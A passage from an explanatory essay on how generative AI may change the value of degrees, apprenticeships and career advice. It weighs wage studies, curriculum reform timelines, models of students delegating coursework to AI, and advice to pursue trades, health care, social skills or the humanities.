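Those averages cover workers aged 16 to 64, so they may understate the change for beginners. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (August 2026), the same economists found that starting wages fell by 10.8 per cent in highly exposed work relative to work with little exposure, but they detected no change in employment. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in the payroll records described earlier, where young people's employment fell and base pay barely moved.

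### Those who say to hurry

Some families had stopped planning for college within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* described Sharon and Anton Korinek, who weren't saving for their children's education. "Our kids aren't going to college," Sharon said. The children were 8 and 6, so the older will reach college age in about 2033. Anton is an economist who studies AI, but everyone Marketplace interviewed who expected an AI revolution admitted they might be wrong.

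Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, advised against doctorates in August 2025. *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* (Fore, 2025) quotes him as saying, "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD." Tarifi thought law and medicine might also take too long, and called what medical schools teach outdated. His prediction can't be checked yet, because someone who started a doctorate that autumn would finish in about 2030. The calculation above partly supports his worry about length, but high pay can make up for a long wait, and the hypothetical medical career in that calculation was about as robust as the four-year degree.

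Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the more modest claim in August 2026 that "college just shouldn't be as long as it is". TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026) reports that he considered two years at Stanford the right amount for him, though he acknowledged that "you don't get to run the experiment twice". He left in 2005 to co-found a company, an option most students don't have.

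### Those who say to study

Universities tend to give the opposite advice, and they have an obvious interest in it. Texas A&M University (2024) quoted Shrihari Sridhar, a senior associate dean at its business school, who said that people had rushed into vocational training before, hoping for a quick return. He thought millions of office jobs might be less vulnerable than people feared, because AI was still mainly doing repetitive tasks. That reason has weakened as AI has taken on longer projects, but slow adoption by employers could still protect office jobs for some time.

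Todd, of 80,000 Hours, recommends caution about long training such as medicine or a PhD, but sees no general problem with one or two years of study. He thinks finishing college is still worth it for most people because it makes them much more employable. He also thinks the case for dropping out has become stronger, but he usually advises students to try to finish sooner instead, unless they already have an offer of paid work.

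In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd also argued against telling a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because the pay gap is still large. If a consultant's pay started at $90,000 and fell by 3 per cent a year, while a plumber's started at $60,000 and rose by 3 per cent a year, the two would take nearly seven years to meet. But if someone were already undecided, Todd would lean further towards a trade than he used to. That seems sensible, since uncertain forecasts should matter most when the choice is close.

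On internet forums, people who expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) have argued about whether a degree is still worth finishing. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, Kuperman (2025), who was due to graduate in 2028, wondered whether to drop out or leave computing. He cited one prediction market that gave AGI a 48 per cent chance of arriving before then. In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, someone who had dropped out advised against it because AI might take much longer than expected. A reply in *less wronger numb89's shortform* argued that study would be useful even if human work lost all its economic value, because it might teach a person how to enjoy life. That may be true, but studying at a library costs less than a degree.

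Many of these writers want to make AI safer before it becomes too powerful, so they care more about having influence in the next few years than about lifetime pay. *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, by a student who had finished one year, is mostly about this. The student expected to put perhaps 15 per cent of full effort into classes by the next term, and so saw the choice as one between leaving and barely studying. The student expected powerful AI soon, but admitted that "my belief in short timelines is pretty unprincipled". A commenter called a degree "a pretty good insurance policy" in case AI took longer.

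*College life with short AGI timelines* is a Harvard graduate's account of choosing courses as if a career might last less than ten years. A hard course is worth the time over a 40-year career, but it takes up a noticeable share of the working time left in a short one. The graduate avoided most time-consuming courses to do research, and later regretted not taking more advanced statistics. The graduate's median estimate for AGI was 20 years away at the start of the degree, fell to three by the final year, and then rose to five. A student who changed plans with each estimate could have switched direction several times before graduating.

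When friends asked one graduate about leaving university, the graduate replied, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate encouraged friends to leave if they had a full-time job to go to, and told the others that university is a "great waiting room" in which to learn and keep applying for jobs. This is good advice for students who pay little for university, but staying is harder to justify at $30,000 a year.

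The argument over doctorates is partly about whether they lock people in. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* objects that they take three to seven years, while *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, from November 2024, replies that a student can leave if something better comes up. In March 2023, Alex Lawsen argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that the person's fit matters more than when AGI arrives. He also saw a PhD as more like a job than a delay, which is reasonable if it pays a salary. By the break-even formula, a long course that costs little, such as a salaried PhD or the electrician's apprenticeship, can still pay off at a higher risk of earnings ending early than a short, expensive one can.

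### Debt, savings and shares

She can also protect herself in ways other than her choice of education, starting with how she pays for it. The College Investor puts the average American borrower's federal student debt at $39,547. Repaying that over ten years at 6 per cent interest would take about $440 a month. If the degree's earnings premium ended three years into repayment, she would still owe about $30,000.

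Writers who expect large changes from AI disagree about borrowing. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) advises against large debts other than a mortgage, because the borrower may have to repay them in a world that still looks normal. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) thinks long-term, fixed-rate debt could be an advantage in an economic boom. His argument applies better to someone who buys an asset that rises in value than to a student, who can't sell her degree if its earnings premium disappears.

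Mowshowitz and Jeff Kaufman both recommend saving. Mowshowitz recalls that RAND's nuclear planners didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them. Kaufman, in *Personal AI Planning*, thinks serious changes could come within two to five years but still saves for retirement. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* instead suggests taking the family trip to Italy now, since AI may make people so rich that the money hardly matters later, or kill them. A commenter there agreed that capital might become worthless but didn't consider that a conclusive reason to spend it.

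Savings can give a young graduate time to adjust, but they can't replace a lost career. If she saves $5,000 a year for five years at a 3 per cent return, she will have about $26,500, enough to replace 16 months of the lost premium. Money she can withdraw easily would help whenever she has to move or retrain, whether or not AI is the reason.

Owning shares could in principle do more, because if AI moves income from workers to the owners of companies, a worker who owns part of those companies gets some of it back. A computing student in *How much money should we be saving for retirement* plans to buy AI shares for this reason. But $26,500 would have to grow more than seventeenfold to match the $462,000 value of a full career's premium, and the gains from AI may go to private companies or to customers through lower prices. If the AI industry slumped, a computing graduate could lose her job and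 much of her savings at once. Broad funds would reduce that risk, but they would rise less if a few AI companies did extremely well. Another commenter in the same discussion thought being able to change direction quickly would be worth more than savings, which is probably true for a 22-year-old with little to invest.

### What else university gives her

A student gets some of a degree's benefits while she is studying, so she keeps them even if the earnings premium later ends. Altman said college was "great to meet people" and to live on his own. The Harvard graduate valued a close group of friends and, as an international student, needed the degree to stay in the United States. Dropping out could shut a student in that position out of the US labour market.

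These memories come from people who went to selective universities and mostly did well afterwards, and they don't show what the same people would have gained from four years of work. Apprentices also make friends and can live away from home. A student can still include such benefits by putting her own dollar value on them. If she would pay $10,000 a year for the experience itself, the invented degree effectively costs $80,000 and breaks even at a yearly risk of about 17.6 per cent. If she would pay the same amount to avoid four more years in classrooms, it effectively costs $160,000 and breaks even at about 8 per cent.

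## What schools and universities can change

A school or university may need years to change what it teaches, far longer than a student needs to change her plans. England is rewriting its national curriculum. An independent review finished in November 2025, and the government opened a consultation on the draft a year later. The Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026) schedules publication of the final version for summer 2027 and first teaching for September 2028. Publication has already slipped from the spring 2027 target in the UK government's *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*.

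New exam courses will take longer. *Curriculum and Assessment Review final report* (2025), from AQA, one of England's exam boards, gives start dates of 2029 and 2030 for new GCSEs (which pupils take at about 16) and 2031 and 2032 for new A-levels (at about 18). ChatGPT has existed for only four years, but a pupil who starts the first new GCSEs in 2029 and goes on to A-levels and a three-year degree will graduate in 2036, more than ten years after the review.

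Universities are somewhat faster. Queen's University in Canada tells its departments to allow 22 to 48 months for a new degree programme, including 8 to 18 months to write the full proposal. A department that began in December 2026 could admit students in September 2029 at the earliest, and its first four-year graduates would leave in 2033, or in 2035 if the process took the full 48 months. Auburn University's *Create a Degree Program* gives 10 to 18 months, so some of the delay depends on how a university runs its approvals.

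Teachers also need time to prepare. A graduate in England usually trains for a year and then spends two years in a supported first job, so most of the people who will teach the 2028 curriculum are already working as teachers. *Navigating the Turbulent Future of AI and Work* (Frueh, 2026) reports a survey of American schoolteachers in which 81 per cent considered AI foundational but only 42 per cent felt prepared to teach it.

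The OECD's *What does research say?* splits the delay in curriculum reform into four parts: recognising that a curriculum needs to change, deciding how to change it, getting the change into classrooms, and waiting for it to affect pupils. Some countries shorten the time spent deciding how to change it by building the curriculum around lasting concepts and leaving space for newer material, according to the OECD's *What types of challenges do countries face in addressing curriculum time lag*. For example, a school system could put probability in the national curriculum and advice on particular AI tools in guidance that it rewrites every year.

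### When AI makes a skill easier to teach

A curriculum that changes slowly does less harm if planners emphasize the right skills. In *Training for Obsolescence?*, a planner divides students' time between skill A, such as routine coding, and skill B, such as negotiation, and emphasizes the wrong one. AI helps more with teaching A but later lowers the pay for it.

The planner chooses t, the time spent on A, to maximise:

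p_A × f_A(t) + p_B × f_B(T − t)

T is the total time, f_A and f_B are how much of each skill students gain with AI's help, and p_A and p_B are what those skills pay today. An informed planner would do the same calculation with the pay students will actually receive. The mismatch is the difference between the two planners' choices of t, as a share of T.

Suppose students divide ten hours a week between two skills, A and B. Each skill grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, and both pay the same. Without AI, the best split is five hours each. If AI lets students learn 50 per cent more of A in the same time, a planner who looks only at today's pay will give A 6.9 hours. But if AI also halves the pay for A, the best choice is 3.6 hours. The planner has then misallocated a third of the timetable, but the students' skills are worth only about 6 per cent less than they could have been,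 because the extra hours on A still teach them something.

The paper proves that the mismatch keeps growing as AI spreads. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- each extra hour on a skill teaches less than the one before;
- AI helps more with teaching A than with teaching B;
- AI lowers the pay for A and does not lower the pay for B;
- the fall in pay matters more than the gain in teaching.

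The last two are the easiest to doubt. In the example, the informed planner reduces the time spent on A only if pay for A falls by more than a third. If pay fell by only a fifth, that planner would increase the time to about 5.9 hours. If AI made people with skill A more valuable, as accounting software seems to have done for accounting clerks, the first planner would be teaching too little of it. The model also ignores how training more or fewer people affects pay.

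The evidence that the skills AI can most help teach are also the most replaceable comes from a small pilot survey. Twenty educators each rated how much AI would help with teaching eight skills, and a language model ranked the skills by how replaceable they would be at work over the next five to ten years. Across the 90 skills with ratings, the rank correlation was 0.377, which, if there were no ties, would mean that the two rankings agreed on the order of about 69 per cent of pairs. But each skill received fewer than two ratings on average, and both rankings are judgements about the future. The paper presents the result only as a reason to study the problem. Better evidence would come from tracking how pay later changes for the skills that schools teach with AI.

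In a version of the model with three levels of pay, basic coding remains useful for checking AI's work and experts are still well paid, but AI replaces people in between. An informed planner would aim for either basic or expert skill, and could switch suddenly between them. For example, expertise is worth pursuing if it adds $20,000 a year to pay and learning it means giving up other skills worth $15,000. If the premium falls to $10,000, the student does better with basic skill and more time for other subjects. The mismatch no longer grows steadily in this version, but a school that taught every pupil a moderate amount of coding could leave them all at the worst level.

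### Coursework that AI can do

Students can also hand in good work without learning anything from it. Davies (2026), in *Course design in the age of AI*, models a student who either works on each task or delegates it to AI. The value of working is:

πxᶯs¹⁻ᶯ − x²/2

Here x is effort, s is skill and π is how much the student cares about the result. The exponent η is high for tasks that mostly need effort, such as a page of similar calculus exercises, and low for tasks that mostly need judgement about which method to use. Working builds skill in proportion to effort, and delegating builds none. The student in the model doesn't care about learning for its own sake.

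Suppose π is 1, the student's skill is 5 and AI's answer is worth 2 to her. She delegates a pure practice exercise because doing it herself is worth only 0.5. Without AI, she would learn the most from a task with an η of about 0.66. With AI, she would delegate that task too, because doing it herself is worth only about 1.2. The teacher has to lower η to about 0.43 before she will do the work herself. She then learns about 5 per cent less than she would have without AI, but she would learn nothing if she delegated the task.

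This remedy would fail if AI's answer were worth more than 5 to her, because no task would then persuade her to do the work. Beginners have little skill and AI keeps improving, so this could become common in introductory courses. Teachers would then need to assign supervised work without AI, although Davies points out that a ban also removes the help AI could give.

Experiments on AI and learning have had mixed results, and the design of the tool seems to matter. In one that Davies cites, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam where no one had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more, but had no clear effect on exam marks.

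Davies also cites Huntington-Klein (2026), who found that access to AI had no effect on high-school test scores, and Chung and colleagues (2026), who found that personalised AI tutoring raised marks in exams taken without AI. A school should therefore judge an AI tool by what pupils can do without it afterwards, because the tool may improve their homework without helping them learn.

### When students have to choose

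Schools can also delay the point at which a wrong guess becomes hard to correct. In the 1970s Finland stopped dividing pupils into academic and other schools at about 11 and kept them together until 16. Pekkarinen, Uusitalo and Kerr (2009) used the reform's region-by-region introduction to estimate that it weakened the link between fathers' and sons' earnings by 23 per cent. Comparing countries, Hanushek and Wößmann (2006) found that early sorting increased inequality in test scores without clearly raising the average.

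These results concern family background, and nobody has shown that pupils sorted later cope better when technology changes. The argument for sorting later is that a 16-year-old knows more about herself than an 11-year-old does, and the labour market has less time to change before she starts work. The disadvantage is that pupils who already know they want practical training have to wait for it.

Universities can also let students choose a subject later. Many Scottish students take several subjects in the first two years of a four-year degree, while English students usually apply to study one. Malamud (2011) found that English graduates were more likely to move into work unrelated to their degree, even though they had more specialised knowledge to lose by switching. He concluded that trying several subjects helps people find one that suits them. But a Scottish degree usually takes a year longer,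 so its graduates start earning later.

### Places and short credentials

A university can change small parts of a degree much faster than it can create a new one. The University of Missouri-Kansas City's *Timelines to Approval by Program Type* gives 18 months for a new major, 12 for a certificate, 6 for a minor and 3 for an emphasis area within a degree. It therefore makes sense to keep majors fairly broad and put fast-changing material in the smaller units. Miami Dade College has instead created whole degrees in applied AI, which Frueh describes as the first of their kind. Their graduates may be in demand now, but AI tools change every few months, faster than a degree can.

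The number of student places is harder to adjust, and a university that expands whenever applications rise can add to the next glut of graduates. A shared first year for computing, statistics and engineering would let the university wait a year before deciding how many places to offer in each subject. It could also agree in advance to move places out of a subject if, for example, graduate employment in that subject falls for two years.

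Certificates that count towards a degree let students stop and return without starting again. Meyer, Bird and Castleman (2022) found that earning a second credential raised employment among working adults in Virginia by about 4 percentage points and their pay by about 7 per cent. The study compared the same people before and after, so the gains could reflect growing ambition rather than the course. It also provides little evidence about students who hold only one short certificate.

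Short courses may be especially vulnerable to students delegating their work to AI. In one of Davies' examples, doubling the quality of AI reduced the skill gained in a five-task course from 1.38 to 1.13 units but raised it in a 20-task course from 6.20 to 7.01. Early on, the teacher has to choose less useful tasks to keep the student working. Later, the student is skilled enough for AI to make her own effort more productive. If this is right, students who take a series of short courses in unrelated subjects could repeat the early stage, when better AI hinders learning, in each course.

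### Placements and Swiss apprenticeships

If employers offer fewer junior jobs, students need another way to get supervised practice. Saniter and Siedler (2014) estimated that internships raised later pay by about 6 per cent, using differences in whether German degrees required one. In an American experiment with invented job applications, Nunley and colleagues (2016) found that listing an internship raised the rate of interview requests by about 14 per cent. Part of that advantage comes from standing out and would probably disappear if every applicant had an internship, but the practice would still be useful.

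Finding enough placements is the harder part. Universities would be asking for them from some of the same employers that have cut junior hiring.

About two-thirds of young people in Switzerland start vocational training after compulsory school, most of them as apprentices who spend three or four days a week at a firm and the rest in class. Employers, regional authorities and the federal government review the training rules for each occupation at least every five years. Apprentices can take a vocational baccalaureate, which leads to universities of applied sciences.

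The outcomes are good on average. In the comparison described earlier, Swiss men with vocational training earned more over their lifetimes than those with a general education. More than a fifth of apprenticeship contracts end early, though most of these apprentices find another training place.

Swiss firms take on apprentices largely because the average apprentice's work is worth more than the training costs. AI could make that work less valuable. Davies describes a model by Garicano and Rayo (2026) in which juniors get their training in return for menial work that AI performs well. Suppose an apprentice produces work worth 25,000 francs a year and costs the firm 23,000. If AI takes over a fifth of that work and nothing replaces it, the firm's gain of 2,000 francs becomes a loss of 3,000. The risk is greater for office apprentices than for apprentice electricians, and the commercial apprenticeship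 is Switzerland's most popular. A government that copied the Swiss system now might have to pay firms to train office workers.

### Adults who return

Singapore has concentrated on adults. Its SkillsFuture programme began in 2015 and gave every citizen aged 25 or over S$500 to spend on approved courses. In 2024 it added S$4,000 for those aged 40 or over, and from 2025 it offered people in that age group up to S$3,000 a month while they trained full time on certain courses. The allowance matters because a 45-year-old who stops work to train can lose far more in wages than they pay in fees.

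About 555,000 people took training supported by the national skills agency in 2024, up from 520,000 the year before, but these figures don't measure whether the training raised their earnings. Open-ended subsidies also attract fraud. In 2017 a criminal group obtained nearly S$40 million through false claims. The government limited the later S$4,000 to courses it thought more likely to help people find work. This is closer to the American programmes that train people for particular jobs and have done well in trials. But narrowing the list of courses makes the scheme depend more on officials' forecasts.

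### What career guidance can do

Information about pay can change students' beliefs without changing their choices. In Finland, Kerr and colleagues (2020) gave final-year pupils at 97 randomly chosen schools figures on earnings and employment for different degrees. A third said they had changed their views, but on average their applications and enrolment did not change. Wiswall and Zafar (2015) found that students at New York University revised their expected earnings when they saw what graduates earned, but that their tastes for subjects mattered more than expected earnings in their choice of major.

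Effects have been larger where students knew less. Jensen (2010) told boys in the Dominican Republic how much more people with extra schooling earned, which most had underestimated. They completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school over the next four years. In Chile, Hastings, Neilson and Zimmerman (2015) found that showing loan applicants the earnings and costs of particular degrees steered some away from low-return degrees but hardly changed how many enrolled.

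The figures in these trials described people who had already graduated. Students who use them to make a choice about 2035 make the same mistake as the planner who values skills at today's pay. Counsellors should still show students the figures, because many start with wrong ideas even about the present, but should include the date of the figures and the number of people they cover.

Conflicting forecasts need different treatment. *Training for Obsolescence?* recommends showing several scenarios with their uncertainty instead of a single estimate, and keeping them out of the targets by which governments judge schools. For each course, a counsellor could put four things on one page:

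- what recent graduates are doing, including those who left the field;
- a high and a low forecast, with what each one measures;
- what would have to happen for each forecast to be right;
- what the student can check before changing course becomes expensive.

Averaging experts' forecasts would hide their reasons for disagreeing, which are the most useful part. For software development, for example, a counsellor could explain that cheaper software might create more work for programmers, or that AI might do that work instead.

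Some popular forecasts don't belong in careers guidance. The OECD repeats a World Economic Forum estimate that 65 per cent of children entering primary school will work in completely new kinds of jobs. People who have tried to trace the figure have not found a study behind it, and even if it were true, it wouldn't help a student choose between nursing and computing.

Nobody has shown that a page like this leads to better choices, because the trials only tested giving students figures on past pay. Those figures had little effect on most students, so a school might do more good by arranging for students to try the work for a short time.

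### More than preparation for work

Many people object to designing education around jobs. At the workshop Frueh describes, Katy Knight, who runs an education foundation, said that schools should produce "a productive and well-rounded citizen", not just a good worker. Paul LeBlanc, a former university president, argues in the Washington Monthly (2026) that a university should above all help students develop as people. He wants students to learn how scientists, artists and historians think, and to have teachers who know them well.

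This view makes part of the curriculum less dependent on forecasts. A history lesson can still be worthwhile if historians' pay falls, because a pupil who learns to judge evidence can use that skill as a voter whatever AI does to employment. England's plans include some teaching of this kind. The Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026) announces compulsory citizenship lessons from primary school onwards, and lessons on misinformation and on how algorithms shape what people see.

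Better labour-market forecasts alone wouldn't solve the problem. In an extension of *Training for Obsolescence?*, a planner who predicts pay perfectly still teaches too little persistence and creativity if nobody counts them as results. The paper assumes that AI teaching tools weaken these qualities, but its survey shows only that educators expect AI to be less useful for teaching them. Schools should therefore test whether the tools weaken these qualities before restricting them.

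The objection is weaker when a university uses it to excuse poor job prospects. A student who borrows $40,000 has to repay it whether or not the course made her a better citizen, so she should know how earlier graduates have fared. LeBlanc himself looks for internships and apprenticeships as well as breadth. A broader education also doesn't have to mean a degree. Swiss apprentices study language and society alongside their trade, and a 16-year-old training as an electrician has as much use for those lessons as one preparing for university.

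## The advice given to students in 2026, tested

Students in 2026 also get career advice from chief executives, university presidents and famous AI researchers. In EAB's *The New Path to Enrollment* (2026), about 10 per cent of American students who started college in 2025 said they had changed their intended major because of AI. EAB, which advises colleges, surveyed 9,516 young people in February and March 2026.

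EAB also asked, "Do you think AI will influence the job/career you pursue?" Of those in college, 42 per cent said yes, 35 per cent said no and 23 per cent were unsure. A student who expects AI to create a better job could also say yes, so the 42 per cent may not all be worried. Asked about their feelings, half chose "uncertain" and 13 per cent chose "optimistic".

Small differences in wording change the results a lot. EAB's earlier survey of high-school students put the share changing majors at 42 per cent, probably because it included changes considered at any point in the college search. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* found that 16 per cent of students had switched because of AI, in an October 2025 survey of 3,801 people from an opt-in online panel. In the August 2026 CNBC poll published by SurveyMonkey (2026), 39 per cent of those in school had considered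 changing their field of study or coursework. CIO Dive reports that the whole sample was 1,686 workers and students, so the student figure comes from only part of it.

Students who switch majors go into a range of fields. *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that 26 per cent of Gallup's switchers moved into social sciences, 17 per cent into business and 13 per cent into technology. Some of the fall in computing enrolment comes from students moving within technology, since nearly 80,000 students had enrolled in data science and analytics by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Michigan Public (2026) adds that fewer international students were coming to the United States.

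Their worries have some basis. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of new graduates from the most AI-exposed majors initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

### What Swiss school-leavers did

Surveys record what students say about their choices. Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023), in *This Time It’s Different*, looked at what they did, using searches on Switzerland's national website for apprenticeship vacancies from January 2021 to June 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when many teenagers were choosing among about 240 occupations. The basic model is:

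log Q = βC + controls

Q is the number of searches for an occupation in one canton on one day, and C is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before it. The controls include the month, the year, the occupation and school holidays. The percentage change in searches is e^β − 1, which comes to a fall of about 8 per cent overall. The fall was much larger for some kinds of work:

| Main kind of work | β | Change in searches |
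|---|---|---|
| Routine mental | −0.184 | −17% |
| Non-routine mental | −0.118 | −11% |
| Non-routine manual | −0.065 | −6% |
| Routine manual | −0.030 | −3% |

Every teenager had heard of ChatGPT, so the model has no unaffected group for comparison, and something else could have reduced searches at the same time. But Goller and colleagues found no drop in the weeks just before the release, and the number of vacancies didn't change significantly.

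The published version of *This time it's different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2025) found no fall in signed apprenticeship contracts, but some evidence that applicants were weaker, especially for commercial apprenticeships. A strong applicant who still wanted office work may therefore have had a better chance of getting a place.

Not every group showed a clear shift. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), 11 per cent of 80 high-school students (about nine) said generative AI had made them more inclined to study computing, and 10 per cent (eight) said it had made them less inclined.

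### Skilled trades

Geoffrey Hinton's advice in June 2025 was "Train to be a plumber", because he thought AI would take a long time to become good at handling physical things (CP24, 2025). He also stressed that confident predictions about AI are hard to make (Legal Cheek, 2025). He has no obvious financial interest in plumbing, but as with radiologists, he was inferring how many workers employers will need from what machines can do.

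Business leaders recommend the trades for a different reason, the demand for workers to build data centres. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told students in May 2026 that this was a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" (Fortune (2026)). Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, expects a "huge boom in blue-collar employment" over the next five years (Fortune (2026)). Nvidia sells the chips that fill data centres, and Blackstone owns a company that builds them. A shortage of electricians delays projects and pushes up wages, so both companies would benefit if more people trained, though the shortage may still be real.

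The timing is awkward for a beginner because an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Someone who starts in 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031, when Gray's five years are nearly over. A large data centre can employ up to 1,500 construction workers but needs only about 50 full-time staff once finished, according to Fortune (2025). Each of those 50 jobs supports another 3.5 nearby, for a total of about 225. An electrician could move to the next site for as long as companies keep building. She could also wire houses and hospitals, and official projections cited by Fortune (2026) put growth in electricians' jobs at 9 per cent over the decade.

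Typical pay is lower than the six-figure salaries in the headlines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put electricians' median pay at about $62,000 in May 2024, compared with $49,500 for all occupations. Some of the highest salaries are for different jobs, such as the $140,000 to $170,000 that Fortune cites for a project manager.

The work is also hard on the body, with a lot of kneeling, climbing and cramped spaces. Suppose an electrician qualifies at 22 and has to stop at 56 instead of 66. With steady pay and a discount rate of 4 per cent, the lost ten years make up only about 10 per cent of the present value, at 22, of her earnings to 66. She would still need another way to earn a living at 56, even though the loss looks small when she starts.

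Entry to a trade is limited because an apprentice needs a firm to take her on, and colleges can add classroom places much faster than firms can add apprenticeships. Enrolment in mechanics and repair programmes at two-year colleges rose by 10.4 per cent in autumn 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). If employers don't add training posts at the same rate, more people will finish a course without finding the supervised work they need. The student's offer from a local firm is therefore worth more than a general recommendation to learn a trade.

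Robots are the main long-term threat. When 1X opened orders for its $20,000 household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have people guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Progress in software since then is weak evidence of progress in robotics, and the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 14 per cent chance to the scenario in which robots fix plumbing by 2030. That is fairly reassuring about the apprenticeship, but she would expect to work until about 2070. Huang's company, Nvidia, also sells chips and software for humanoid robots, so it could profit from machines that compete with the workers he is encouraging.

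The advice fails if capable robots become cheap. The version that relies on building data centres could fail much sooner, if companies stop building them. Computing graduates and electricians who depend on data centres could then lose work at the same time, so the apprenticeship would protect her less than it seems to.

### Health care

Careers advisers and researchers often recommend health care, and Steele and Cruz found many well-paid, low-exposure occupations there. Hospitals that are short of staff and colleges with nursing courses to fill also stand to benefit from this advice. The advice combines three claims that could each be wrong independently: an ageing population will need more care, the law requires licensed people to provide it, and AI can't do the work.

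The first claim is the strongest, because most people who will be old in 2045 are already adults. More patients can protect jobs even if AI does part of the work. If demand for care rises by 20 per cent and AI lets each nurse look after 10 per cent more patients, hospitals need about 9 per cent more nurses, but they need about 8 per cent fewer if each nurse can look after 30 per cent more patients. Hiring also depends on hospital budgets, as it has in Britain.

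Licensing is less secure because governments can change it. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the safeguards. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

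These pilots cover a small part of medicine, but they weaken the third claim for work that consists mainly of asking questions and choosing from a list. They provide much less evidence about washing a patient, inserting a drip or noticing that someone has become confused. A student who wants protection from AI should therefore look at the particular job. A ward nurse and a person who answers medical questions by phone both work in health care, but AI could take over much more of the second job.

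The advice does worst if governments loosen the rules, hospitals face tight budgets and robots learn physical care. Any one of these would weaken the advice, though a nurse could probably cope with looser prescribing rules if demand kept growing.

### "Human" skills

In spring 2026 Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old student in Ohio, switched her major from business analytics to marketing to build critical thinking and interpersonal skills, keeping analytics as a minor. *Meet a 20-year-old student who changed her major to marketing* (Gecker and Sanders, 2026) describes her choice as an attempt to "AI-proof" her career. OpenAI's vice president of education also recommends critical thinking, leadership, collaboration and general AI literacy, according to Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors*. OpenAI sells AI to schools and employers, so it benefits when people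 believe AI leaves plenty for humans to do.

The best evidence for this advice predates generative AI. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of American employment between 1980 and 2012. Jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Pay and employment grew especially strongly in jobs that required both, so Timperman's decision to keep analytics fits Deming's evidence better than dropping it would have.

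Deming's explanation is that people with good social skills lose less output to coordinating with colleagues. Suppose two colleagues each produce 6 units a day alone, or 10 if each does what they are best at and they trade the rest. Explaining, negotiating and fixing misunderstandings reduces each person's output by 1 unit if they work well together and by 3 if they don't. Good social skills therefore raise each person's output from 7 units a day to 9.

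AI could weaken this effect even if it had no social skills itself. If it raised what each person could produce alone to 9 but did nothing for the team, the pair who worked badly together could work separately and match the other pair. If AI raised the team's output as well, social skills would keep their value. In the CNBC poll, 23 per cent of workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them, which is a small sign of AI replacing contact between colleagues.

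Many people also assume that AI is bad at dealing with people, which is doubtful for conversations on a screen:

- **Advice:** Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum. Health professionals who didn't know which was which preferred ChatGPT's in 79 per cent of evaluations, and rated its answers as empathetic far more often. The doctors were volunteers writing short replies to strangers, so this wasn't a test of how they treat their own patients.
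- **Teaching:** Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, tested a specially designed AI tutor with 194 physics students at Harvard. They learned about twice as much in a session with the tutor as in a good class. The sessions covered only two topics, with students who were already motivated.
- **Care:** Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave adults with mental health problems a therapy chatbot. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half among users who had it. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist.

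Even if a machine does this work well, people may still want some of it done by a person who remembers them, can hold their hand or will take the blame for a mistake. But demand for human contact doesn't guarantee good pay. Nursing aides, for example, provide it for low wages. The advice fails if customers accept talking to an AI instead, or if so many people move into personal services that pay falls.

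### The humanities

The case for the humanities usually starts from the same skills. Christina Paxson, president of Brown University, told a meeting at Stanford that the fundamentals of a liberal education were probably more important than learning to code in Java. She also admitted that "none of us know" what students will need in 10 to 30 years. That admission is more persuasive than her recommendation, because Brown sells a liberal education. In CBS News' *Why the liberal arts can help young Americans prepare*, Arun Gupta, who runs an organisation that recruits people into public service, argues that AI is "coming after IQ, not EQ" (emotional intelligence).

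The value of communication skills is a weak reason to choose a humanities degree, since nurses, teachers and salespeople also learn to communicate, and a history student may spend most of her time reading alone. Language models are also particularly good at summarising texts and writing essays, which is how humanities students usually show what they have learned. The Swiss teenagers seem to have noticed this, since Goller and colleagues found some of the largest falls in searches for occupations that need strong language skills.

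The evidence on pay is only partly encouraging for humanities students. Deming and Noray found that the earnings lead of computing and engineering graduates narrows with age, but most other graduates still haven't caught up at 50. Humanities students also depend heavily on employers who will train generalists, and hiring for junior office jobs has weakened. If it doesn't recover, the financial case for a humanities degree fails.

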